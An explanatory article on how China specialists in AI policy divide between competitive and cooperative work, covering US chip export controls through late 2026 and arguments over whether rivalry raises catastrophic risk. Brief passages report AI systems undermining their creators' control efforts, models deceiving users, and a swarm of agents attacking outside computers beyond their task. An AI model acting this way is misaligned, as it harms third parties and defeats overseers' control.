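# China expertise and AI risk: working on competition or on cooperation

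## What China specialists do in AI policy, and for whom

In AI policy, a China specialist is someone whose work relies on knowledge of China's language, institutions, politics or technology sector. Governments, research institutes and companies hire these specialists for two different kinds of job. Two specialists might read the same Chinese documents, share the worry that advanced AI could cause harm on a very large scale, and take different jobs to reduce that danger. One drafts rules to keep the most capable chips out of Chinese data centres, while the other arranges meetings where American and Chinese scientists discuss how AI systems fail.

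Drafting chip rules is competitive work, which aims to preserve or widen an American or allied advantage over China in AI. Arranging the meetings is cooperative work, which aims to reduce shared risks from AI together with Chinese actors and also includes joint technical standards and translation. The cooperative field is small. *China-related AI safety and governance*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, estimates that fewer than 1,000 people worldwide work full-time on AI governance, and that under a tenth of them are trying to improve coordination between China and the West. The guide calls these figures rough, and they date from about 2021.

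### Risk, compute, controls and talks

Catastrophic risk from AI means the chance of very large and possibly irreversible harm. The harm could come from loss of control, where AI systems act in ways their makers did not intend and cannot stop; from misuse, such as using AI to develop a biological weapon; or from war, if AI upsets the military balance or rivalry over the technology turns violent. Chinese officials acknowledged loss of human control and a higher chance that someone misuses chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons in their AI governance framework 2.0, released in 2025. Relations between Washington and Beijing matter because developers who compete on speed may cut corners on safety, and neither government can stop that alone.

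Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI models. They get it from specialised chips, which they buy or rent by the hour from someone else's data centre. Chip export controls restrict the sale to China of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. Governments that want to slow a rival's AI programme restrict chip sales because few companies can make the chips and because officials can count them at a border, which they cannot do with ideas or researchers. The American rules require a company to apply for a licence to ship a controlled chip, and officials judge the application under a published standard. Under a "presumption of denial" they refuse unless the applicant gives them strong reason to agree, while under "case-by-case review" they weigh each sale on its merits. Switching from one standard to the other can open or close a market without changing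 the list of controlled goods.

Official talks are meetings between governments. After one in November 2026, US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent announced that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Track-two talks are meetings between experts who have no official standing. At one in Shanghai in 2025, which 80,000 Hours describes, leading Chinese scientists and governance experts agreed that some current AI systems already show "the capability and propensity to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts". Participants cannot commit their governments to anything, but they can speak more freely than diplomats, and some advise officials who later take part in official talks.

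### The employers

In Washington, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues chip export controls and decides licence applications, but it does not act alone. When it announced its latest rule in November 2026, BIS (2026) attributed the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's foreign policy staff. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) took that wording as a sign that the agencies had split over whether to issue the rule at all. A specialist who joins the bureau to tighten controls may end up processing exports, because staff can also come under pressure to approve sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* cites three people with knowledge of the matter who said that Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, had pressed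 staff to speed up approvals.

Congress employs China specialists too. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party holds hearings and publishes investigations and policy recommendations. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the November rule as a way to protect "America's lead in the AI race". His statement is typical of how elected officials justify the controls, and it does not mention accidents or loss of control. Specialists outside government reach Congress by testifying. Researchers from CSET, CNAS and GovAI, three of the institutes described below, have appeared before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress.

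Think tanks turn research into recommendations for officials, and most of the large ones do some work on both competition and cooperation. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), at Georgetown University, analyses China's technology sector and publishes English translations of Chinese AI documents. RAND, a nonprofit that does much of its research under contract to the US government, produces technical and strategic studies, including work on compute. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) concentrates on defence and has published proposals against chip smuggling. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace is known in this field for studies of how Chinese officials and scholars make AI regulation. Scholars at the Brookings Institution have held track-two talks on AI and national security with the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University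 in Beijing. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, heads the Tsinghua center.

Smaller research groups formed to study AI risk itself. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), in Britain, studies how governments and companies could manage advanced AI. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, in Washington, has worked on the enforcement of chip controls, among other subjects. 80,000 Hours expects groups with a long-term focus, such as GovAI, to leave more room for research on coordination than national security think tanks, which policymakers look to for advice on how to gain or keep a strategic advantage. It doubts that groups like GovAI can afford many full-time China staff.

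Concordia AI, a Beijing organization set up for engagement, reports in English on AI safety research and policy in China, works with Chinese developers on risk management, and connects foreign and Chinese experts. The Chinese counterparts in this work have close ties to the state. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology answers to the industry ministry, and the dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance chairs an expert committee that the science ministry set up. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence runs conferences that promote international work on AI safety, but it is also under US trade restrictions. An official who works on restricting Chinese institutions can therefore make it harder for a colleague to invite their scientists to a workshop.

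### What the specialist adds

The most basic contribution China specialists make is reading Chinese sources. Jeffrey Ding, who writes the translation newsletter ChinAI, has pointed out that Chinese outlets quickly translate Western coverage of AI, while little Chinese coverage is translated for Western readers. An American official who can't read Chinese therefore knows less about the Chinese debate than a Chinese counterpart knows about the American one. CSET's translations, Ding's newsletter and Stanford University's DigiChina project exist partly to correct this.

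Judging Chinese AI capability takes technical skills as well as language skills. A specialist may have to say how good a Chinese model is, which chips its developers used and how they got them. In November 2026 The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* described a study that found numerical patterns in the weights of openly released Chinese models, the parameters a model learns in training. The researchers took these patterns as signs that the developers had trained on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from China. Such evidence is indirect, and an analyst has to weigh it alongside company statements, procurement records and rumour.

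Knowing who makes decisions in China may be the hardest of the three to replace. American permission to sell a chip does not mean that a Chinese company will receive it, because Beijing can block the purchase. Jacob Feldgoise, a CSET researcher, told reporters that China had largely refused deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chip even before Nvidia stopped shipping it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). People designing export controls need to know this, because a licence neither earns Nvidia money nor helps a Chinese laboratory if Beijing blocks the sale. People planning a dialogue need the same kind of knowledge to tell which Chinese professors have influence with a ministry.

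### US chip controls from 2022 to late 2026

The current US controls on chip exports to China began on 7 October 2022. BIS later described their purpose as limiting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes three layers of controls. The United States blocked the chips, then the software and machinery needed to design and make them, and then the components China would need to build that machinery at home.

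Nvidia, whose processors dominate the market, responded by making weaker versions for Chinese customers, the A800 and H800. On 17 October 2023 BIS tightened the limits to cover these as well. Nvidia then produced the H20, designed to stay just inside the new limits, according to Built In's *A Guide to How America Controls Nvidia Chip Exports to China*. On 2 December 2024 BIS published two more rules on chips and chipmaking equipment and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. According to the legal summary *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules (2024)*, the aim was to further impair China's capacity to produce advanced chips for weapons and AI.

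In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended chip export licensing to most of the world to stop buyers from passing chips on to China. Caixin Global (2025) lists two companion measures: restrictions on the export of model weights and stricter conditions on contract chip manufacturers such as Taiwan's TSMC. It had little practical effect because the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

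In April 2025 the US administration told Nvidia that it would need a special licence to sell its H20 chip to China, which in effect stopped the sales. In July Nvidia said that Washington had promised to grant the licences. Soon afterwards Beijing reportedly told Chinese firms not to buy the chip and pushed them toward domestic suppliers, according to Energy Daily.

On 8 December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the more powerful H200 in exchange for a payment to the US government, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). The following month, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments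 to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included independent testing in the United States and a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half the quantity that American customers receive. On 14 January 2026 Trump also imposed a 25 per cent duty on imports of certain advanced chips. According to Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026), the duty could apply to sales to China because a chip made abroad would presumably enter the United States, and incur the tariff, before being exported under licence.

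Rented compute remained a gap in US export controls. In September 2025 the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* listed third-party computing as a part of the supply chain still open to China, and BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity was a service outside its rules. A Chinese company could therefore use chips in, say, Malaysia that it could not import. The bureau acted against this with the rule it released in mid-November 2026, which took effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

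Under that rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other restricted countries. The unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. An H200 rates a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them, a small number compared with the clusters that train leading models. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) describes two more provisions that widen the rule's reach. If a data centre will not give enough information about its customers, BIS presumes that the supplier knows a licence is necessary. BIS also considers the risk of diversion unusually high in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore,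 Thailand and Brazil, so shipments there now need licences too, with an exception for American-owned users. The same rule formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule.

As of early December 2026, US policy allows Nvidia to sell the H20 and H200 to vetted Chinese buyers under licence, but bars sales of its newer Blackwell and Rubin chips. In practice, few of the permitted chips are reaching China. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on 17 November that the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China, but did not explain why. Around 600,000 H200s were then in Hong Kong, waiting for Beijing to let them in. Data centres that already served Chinese customers have 90 days from 19 November, or until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026). BIS has not yet explained how it will judge those applications,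 and the rule is open for public comment until January. How much these controls hold back Chinese AI is disputed.

### Where the specialists part

Supporters of competitive work argue that a secure American lead gives careful developers time to make AI safe, and that competitive pressure makes China more willing to accept limits. Opponents argue that it increases AI risk by contributing to a race in which both countries cut corners and stop trusting each other. A third group wants to keep the chip advantage while building the contacts and technical knowledge that any agreement with China would need.

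## The case that competing with China reduces catastrophic risk

Supporters of competitive work who worry about catastrophic risk make five separate arguments for that work. A specialist can accept one and reject the rest. Which ones they accept affects policy, because an argument that justifies blocking a chip sale may not justify blocking compute rentals. Several of the arguments depend on the lead, meaning the gap in time or capability between the most advanced American and Chinese AI systems.

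### A lead gives developers time for safety work

It takes time to test a new model, work out why it misbehaves and fix it, and a company that takes that time risks losing customers to a competitor that doesn't. A lead over foreign competitors makes the delay less risky. If Chinese laboratories were a year behind, American ones could spend several months on safety and still have the more capable system. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, includes competition with China in its plan for managing AI systems that carry out AI research. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* gives as the reason that a longer American lead would "buy more time to manage risks".

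For this to work, Chinese developers have to be behind and stay behind while the Americans slow down. Researchers have to know what to do with the extra time, and American developers have to spend it on safety instead of building the next model sooner.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argues that researchers now know how to use extra time. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he writes that a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak to show the behaviour that worries people. He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive their users and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can now study this behaviour directly. He believes that one or two extra years before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

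Whether China would catch up during a slowdown depends partly on how Chinese developers make progress. US security agencies accuse them of training their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation. China's commerce ministry calls the accusation groundless, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). If the agencies are right, a slower American frontier would also slow China, because the American models within reach of Chinese companies would be weaker, as AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues. *America First*, a newsletter essay, asks whether the United States is so far ahead that it could slow down without Chinese agreement.

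The argument depends most on American developers choosing to use the country's lead for safety, because individual companies decide how fast to go. If Chinese laboratories are a year behind the leading American company and the second American company is a month behind it, the leader has only a month to spare. Amodei accepts this, and he proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. He notes that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support.

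### Fewer developers can cause a catastrophe

Any organisation that can train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, might lose control of it, have it stolen or misuse it. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, an essay in the newsletter Silicon Ranch, argues that the risk of a catastrophe rises as powerful AI spreads to more actors, and that chip controls reduce this risk by limiting the spread.

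Suppose, for illustration, that each developer independently has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. With six developers, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁶, or about 5.9 per cent. With three, it is about 3 per cent. Halving the number of developers roughly halves the risk, provided that the remaining three behave as they did before.

The argument depends most on that proviso. If the remaining developers became more reckless, perhaps because the excluded country responded with a crash programme of its own, total risk could rise even with fewer developers. The calculation also gives no reason to exclude Chinese developers in particular, since closing three American laboratories would have the same effect. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* concedes this. People can agree that powerful AI would be safer in fewer hands, but they can't agree on whose, and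 American researchers tend to assume it should be in the hands of the United States and its allies. The essay therefore warns them not to expect Chinese colleagues to welcome export controls as shared safety work.

The same essay compares chip controls to limits on the spread of nuclear weapons. Governments try to keep other countries from building bombs while working with them on the safety of power stations and waste. The essay also proposes ending chip sales to China but giving Chinese companies broad access to rented compute, with checks for dangerous uses. Most advocates of competition would reject this policy. If the main concern is how many actors independently control frontier compute, renting is safer than selling, because the owner of a data centre can cut off a customer. The American rule of November 2026 instead restricted remote access.

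### Controls give the United States leverage

On the leverage argument, chip controls make China more willing to accept limits on AI because they lead China to expect that it would lose a race. People who work on export control policy compare this to arms control, where states give up weapons as part of a treaty, not before it. If the United States let China buy unlimited compute before reaching an agreement, China would be well placed to race and would have less reason to sign one.

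The argument has four premises:

1. Beijing judges any proposed agreement against what it expects to happen without one.
2. A shortage of compute makes Beijing expect to lose a race.
3. Controls maintain the shortage, and China can't soon end it by making its own chips.
4. Washington would give something in return, by easing the controls or by limiting its own developers.

Supporters also argue that, after four years of US restrictions on chip sales to China, most of the diplomatic damage is already done. They think relaxing the restrictions now would give up the advantage gained from them without restoring Chinese trust. Anyone who accepts this argument should oppose the decision to license sales of Nvidia's H200, unless China makes a concession in return.

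A newer version of this argument changes what the United States would offer. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal to slow AI development if it would keep China permanently in second place, and that the United States should therefore be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. If Salib is right, American negotiators cannot use the US lead to get a deal and also insist that the deal preserve it.

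The argument depends most on the last of the four premises. Controls work as a bargaining tool only if the government intends to bargain with them and the Chinese side believes that it does. The stated purpose of the controls is military, and an agreement on AI safety would not achieve it. Critics also argue that a deal needs trust as well as pressure, and that the controls reduce trust that is already scarce. IFP tries to prepare for both needs by recommending that the government use its AI dialogue with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways of verifying that each side complies.

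### An authoritarian state could use AI to make its rule permanent

An AI system that does exactly what its owners ask could still produce a catastrophe if the owners run an authoritarian state. In *AI and the American Dream*, his 2026 testimony to a Senate committee, David Feith says such a state could combine voice recordings, biometric scans, location data, purchases and medical records to track and coerce its own people individually. He says twentieth-century dictators had no such reach. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), describes soldiers as a check on governments because trained professionals sometimes refuse unlawful orders, which a fully automated drone army might not do.

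The danger abroad comes from one state getting far ahead of another in AI. Amodei suggests that a country facing a rival three years ahead of it could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Tarun Chhabra, who leads national security policy at Anthropic, told a Senate committee that the choice was between AI built in democracies and AI built in authoritarian states. Chhabra (2025) said the one point he wanted the senators to take away was access to advanced chips.

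This reasoning assumes that AI will confer decisive power, that the Chinese government would use that power for repression or domination, and that democracies would use it better. Amodei does not take the last assumption for granted. He asks for a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and doubts that it is safe to leave powerful AI entirely to governments or to companies. So democracies would have to restrain themselves by law before their lead brought the benefit he expects.

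The most important premise is that the harm would be permanent. The Chinese state monitored and repressed its citizens before modern AI, and it still does. This becomes a catastrophic risk only if AI lets a government entrench itself so firmly that no later uprising, succession struggle or foreign pressure can remove it. The same applies to military dominance, which would have to outlast the next few generations of models. The American monopoly on nuclear weapons ended after four years, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb.

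### Controls slow China without speeding up American laboratories

A government can widen its lead by speeding up its own developers, with subsidies, cheap electricity and light regulation, or by slowing down its rival's. Speeding up its own developers brings forward the date when someone builds a dangerous system, but slowing the rival's need not. Someone who fears loss of control can therefore consistently support chip controls and oppose subsidies for American AI companies.

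Supporters must first show that a lack of chips holds Chinese developers back. Feith reports IFP's estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce only 1 to 2 per cent as much AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. That is equivalent to between 62,000 and 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, compared with about 6.9 million for the United States. Feith also says that leaders of Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have publicly described limited access to advanced chips as their main constraint. However, his testimony also gives a median estimate that smugglers supplied about a third of China's total compute through 2025, which counts against this claim.

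Supporters also have to show that controls do not simply push China to build a better chip industry of its own. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries, drones and high-speed rail without facing comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance began before the chip rules. He thinks China would want its own chips anyway, and that selling it American ones would pay for the effort. Other analysts dispute the size of the effect.

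But the argument depends most on American developers not speeding up in response to the controls. If Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, a chip it cannot sell in Shanghai will go to another buyer, which may well be an American laboratory. American developers could also speed up if the officials who restrict China in order to win refuse, for the same reason, to restrict companies at home. Feith sees no conflict between tight export controls and light regulation of domestic AI. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei writes that controls are "not a way to duck the competition" and that American companies must have better models to prevail. Neither man claims in these texts that controls would let American developers slow down.

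### Supporters of controls want different things

People support chip controls for different reasons. *Export Controls Are AI Safety* distinguishes researchers who care only about dangers such as human extinction from China hawks and protectionists. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which criticizes the controls, names compute governance, the idea that governments can steer AI by regulating the hardware, as one of the controls' two main sources. CSET's early papers on chip controls helped bring that idea to Washington.

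People who want primacy want the United States to stay ahead because they value being ahead. The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* reports that Trump answered Amodei's call for a slowdown with "whoever wins AI wins". People who want protection for industry care about which companies make the sales, and chip controls divide them because Nvidia loses customers while American AI developers that compete with Chinese ones benefit. The Chip EQUIP Act, one of several bills that Feith supports, would keep Chinese and other suspect machinery out of chip factories that receive American public money. Feith defends it on security grounds, but it would also shield American toolmakers from competition.

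| Argument | Safety | Primacy | Protection for industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lead buys time | Central | Not needed, because the aim is to keep moving | Not needed |
| Fewer frontier developers | Central | Useful where the developers are Chinese | Useful where they are foreign competitors |
| Leverage for an agreement | Central for anyone who wants a treaty | Not needed | Not needed |
| Authoritarian AI is a catastrophe | Helpful but optional | Central | Not needed |
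| Controls slow China, not American laboratories | Needed in full | Needs only the slowing of China | Needs only the slowing of China |

A specialist who joins a coalition for chip controls will find that its members agree only until circumstances change. If China offered to accept limits that inspectors could verify, members motivated by safety would consider giving up some of the controls in exchange, but those who want American primacy would have little reason to. If American laboratories proposed to slow down together, the safety-motivated members would see that as the purpose of the American lead, while the others would see it as a waste of that lead. Many people hold several of these motives at once, as *Export Controls Are AI Safety* acknowledges, and they may not know which matters most to them until they face such a choice.

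### Dario Amodei's position

Amodei has defended chip controls as firmly as anyone who also warns about losing control of AI. He has a commercial interest in the controls because Anthropic competes with Chinese developers. His reasons for wanting a lead over China have also changed.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that performed close to some American ones at a lower cost, and many commentators concluded that US export controls on chips had failed. Amodei disagreed. He expected AI that is smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. He argued that if China could get those chips, both it and the United States would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If China could not get them, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for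 a time. He thought smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, but not a hundred billion. He wanted to deny China military dominance, but not the medical and scientific benefits of AI.

His later essays put more weight on the dangers of the technology itself. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he wrote that democracies had to move fast enough to outpace autocracies and carefully enough to avoid a catastrophe, according to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI's fast-coming changes*. In his June essay on policy, he proposed a coalition of democracies that would share chips and chipmaking machines among its members and deny them to adversaries. Other countries could join by meeting the coalition's standards, and Amodei hoped that "the entire world" eventually would. The plan combines pressure with cooperation, because denying countries chips is meant to make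 them want to join.

By September 2026 Amodei was asking for a slowdown. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI systems had begun to speed up the building of their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and that July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside computers unrelated to their task. He proposed three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, developers in democracies would agree on standards and limits, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking into account how hard it is to check compliance.

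The same essay calls on Washington to withhold advanced chips from China, act against smuggling and distillation, and keep a lead "as large as possible" (NDTV, *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*). Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). But he also writes that pacing AI globally "will require cooperation with China" (quoted by KPBS).

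In a passage that Bauschard (2026) criticises in *The Race to What?*, Amodei argues that democracies can slow down on their own only by as much as they are ahead. If they slow by more, developers associated with the Chinese Communist Party will overtake them and run the risks that American companies were trying to avoid. Amodei therefore wants chip controls, which lengthen the period in which democracies can be cautious alone, and talks with China, because any further slowdown needs Chinese agreement. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement in Amodei's essay, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. Amodei's model for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement is SALT, the American-Soviet talks that capped nuclear missiles. The newspaper's columnist points out that satellites could count missiles, but nobody can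 yet measure from outside how fast an AI system is improving itself.

The Standard reports that Amodei has called the possibility that China refuses to slow down the "toughest dilemma" in his proposal. China's first public responses were hostile. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, objected to "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition", and the state-run Global Times read the essay as a plan to contain China.

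In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, Amodei sets out principles for American legislation, including a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a powerful new model to build its successor. He still rejects a complete halt as "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). He also announces that Anthropic has delayed the start of training on its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment (making a model act as its developers intend). The delay is a small example of a company spending time on safety, though Anthropic is the only source for it.

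The waiting period weakens his 2025 argument that a temporary American lead might become a lasting one because AI systems would help make smarter AI systems. He now considers that process dangerous enough to need a speed limit, and a country that observes the limit gives up some of the compounding progress that was supposed to make its lead last. In his current plan, the United States uses up its lead to make time for safety work. If that time runs out before the work is done, it will need an agreement with China.

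## The case that competing with China raises catastrophic risk

Critics of competitive work doubt that the United States can press China hard on AI while its own developers slow down, as Amodei's plan requires. They expect the pressure to speed up development in both countries and weaken the people there who argue for caution. Some of their objections apply to a crash programme to build more powerful AI, others to chip controls, and others mainly to the way officials and companies talk about China.

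### Racing developers cut corners on safety

A company that spends a month on safety tests loses more customers when a competitor is close behind, so it tests less in a close race. A government that wants its country to win has a reason to push companies to move faster, or at least not to slow them down. In formal models of technology races, closer competition leads to less safety work under some assumptions but not others.

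Much of the evidence consists of what AI companies say about themselves. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), who criticise American policy on both export controls and regulation in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI*, leading American laboratories argued for years that they could not slow down because China would not. Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, made the point together at the World Economic Forum. If they meant it, competition with China was already making them go faster than they thought wise, but a company that wanted to keep its pace for commercial reasons would have said the same.

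American AI companies would race one another even if China had no AI industry. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, while the Chinese developer Zhipu AI has raised about $2 billion in total, including its stock market listing, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* notes that industry makes most AI breakthroughs, unlike in nuclear weapons. A San Francisco lab deciding whether to delay a release by a month probably worries more about a rival across town than about one in Hangzhou.

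Critics can accept this and still blame the rivalry with China, because only the US government can make all American developers slow down together, and a government has more reason than a company to care which country is ahead. They argue that the rivalry raises risk by giving the government a reason not to intervene. Axios (2025) described a broad bipartisan desire to outcompete China at a time when neither the Trump administration nor Congress planned much regulation of AI. This does not prove that the desire to compete caused the reluctance to regulate.

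The argument applies most directly to policies that speed up American development. It applies to chip controls only if they also speed up American laboratories. In November 2024 a government commission proposed a policy that would certainly have sped them up.

### The call for a Manhattan Project

All 12 members of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) voted to approve its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), published on 19 November. The commissioners made 32 recommendations and marked ten as the most important. In the first, they asked Congress to "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental tasks. They also wanted two measures that do not concern safety. One was long-term government contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies.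 The other was for the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX rating", the highest priority in American military procurement, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders first.

One of them, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". The journalist Garrison Lovely searched the report for evidence the same day. In Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, he wrote that he found only a handful of mentions of AGI in its 793 pages, all in passages recommending that the US race to build it. He concluded that nothing in the report supported Helberg's claim.

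The commission's chapter on technology, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), supports his view. In an AI section of more than 20 pages, the commissioners cite a 2017 government plan to make China a leader in AI by 2030, subsidies for buyers of Chinese AI chips, and a target of raising national computing power by about half between 2023 and 2025. This is good evidence that the Chinese state wants a strong AI industry, but none of it concerns AGI.

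Some of the evidence the commissioners cite even suggests that China was badly placed to race. They write that the United States leads in most of the ingredients of advanced AI and that censorship may hold Chinese models back. They report that Chinese industry insiders thought the country's companies were at least a year behind, and that Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, thought they were at least two years behind. On military AI, the commissioners rely on a CSET study of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, a sample they call dated. The researchers linked 119 of the contracts to AI, mostly for autonomous vehicles and reconnaissance. CSET also testified to the commissioners in February 2024, but mainly about investment and the commercial development of AI.

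Lovely also lists technical mistakes. The commissioners refer to "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and call OpenAI "a closed model", though it is a company. Their definition of AGI covers systems "as good as" humans but also requires them to surpass the sharpest minds at every task, so it is unclear when the programme would have succeeded. These mistakes suggest that nobody with technical knowledge checked the proposal for wartime priority, but they aren't evidence about Chinese intentions. Lovely himself was wrong to count 344 endnotes in the whole report, since the technology chapter alone reaches note 289 before its discussion of AI ends.

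Lovely's evidence that China was not racing is thinner. He points out that the 2017 plan aimed for an AI industry worth one trillion yuan by 2030, or about $190 billion by his conversion, while a market forecast put the global industry at $827 billion that year. To him that looks like an ordinary goal for industrial growth. But Chinese officials wrote the plan five years before ChatGPT, so it can't show what they wanted in late 2024. Lovely also cites a Communist Party document of July 2024, which Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment read as the clearest sign yet that concern about AI safety had reached the top leadership. Lovely advises caution about all such statements and does not claim to know that China was not pursuing AGI, but he did show that the commissioners had not made their case.

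As a precedent, he cites the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned that the Soviet Union had more nuclear missiles than the United States. The claim helped justify a large military build-up. Later intelligence showed the Soviets had four intercontinental missiles and the Americans had dozens.

The physicist Steve Hsu, whom the pseudonymous essayist Gwern calls a long-time China hawk, met investors, officials and researchers in China in 2024. According to a comment by Gwern that Lovely reprinted, Hsu reported that there was no Chinese Manhattan Project and little interest in starting one, because people expected China to catch up within a few years of any American breakthrough and make most of the money. This is one man's account of his conversations, and he gave it before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

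The proposal seems to have faded. The commission's next annual report, in November 2025, put a new federal body for economic statecraft at the top of its list of recommendations, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. In Chinese state media, *US report on China slammed* (Xu and Yang, 2024) attacked the 2024 report, but began with its proposals on trade, industry and consumer products.

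### Talk of a race can start one

Critics of the commission's proposal feared that it would cause the race it described. That could happen only if China's leaders are not already racing to AGI, pay attention to what Americans say about it, and are willing to change course in response.

There is fair evidence that the Chinese government was not racing to build AGI, at least until early 2026. Its main AI plan, the "AI+" initiative, aims to spread AI through industry and does not mention AGI, according to Transformer. In its March 2026 five-year plan, Beijing promised only to "explore development paths" for general AI. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party that the United States would have the decisive advantage if everything came down to compute and a race to AGI. He sees Chinese developers as competing on efficiency and adoption instead.

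Transformer also reports that Beijing has made no concerted move to centralise compute, which a state AGI project would need. However, the American commissioners describe a national network, still under construction in 2024, that would pool computing power from data centres across China. Its purpose was to give many users access to compute, and the commissioners do not describe it as preparation for one giant training run. A secret programme would also be unlikely to appear in published plans. Graylin and Rosenwasser prefer to judge China by its conduct. They argue that a country that put winning the race above everything else would not have discouraged its own companies from buying Nvidia's H200, which is better than the Chinese chips available to them. But a government might have done the same if it expected a long contest and did not trust its supplier.

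The best-known evidence that Beijing reacts to American moves dates from May 2017, when Google's AlphaGo program defeated China's top player at the board game Go. Chinese commentators called the defeat a "Sputnik moment", and two months later the government published its plan to lead in AI by 2030. National plans usually take longer than two months to write, so the match may only have added urgency. In any case, China was reacting to a demonstration of what AI could do. This suggests that an American AGI programme would be far more likely than a commissioner's remark to Reuters to provoke a Chinese one.

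The evidence that race rhetoric alone has an effect is more anecdotal. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the Trump administration released its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Sacks told Transformer that a Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

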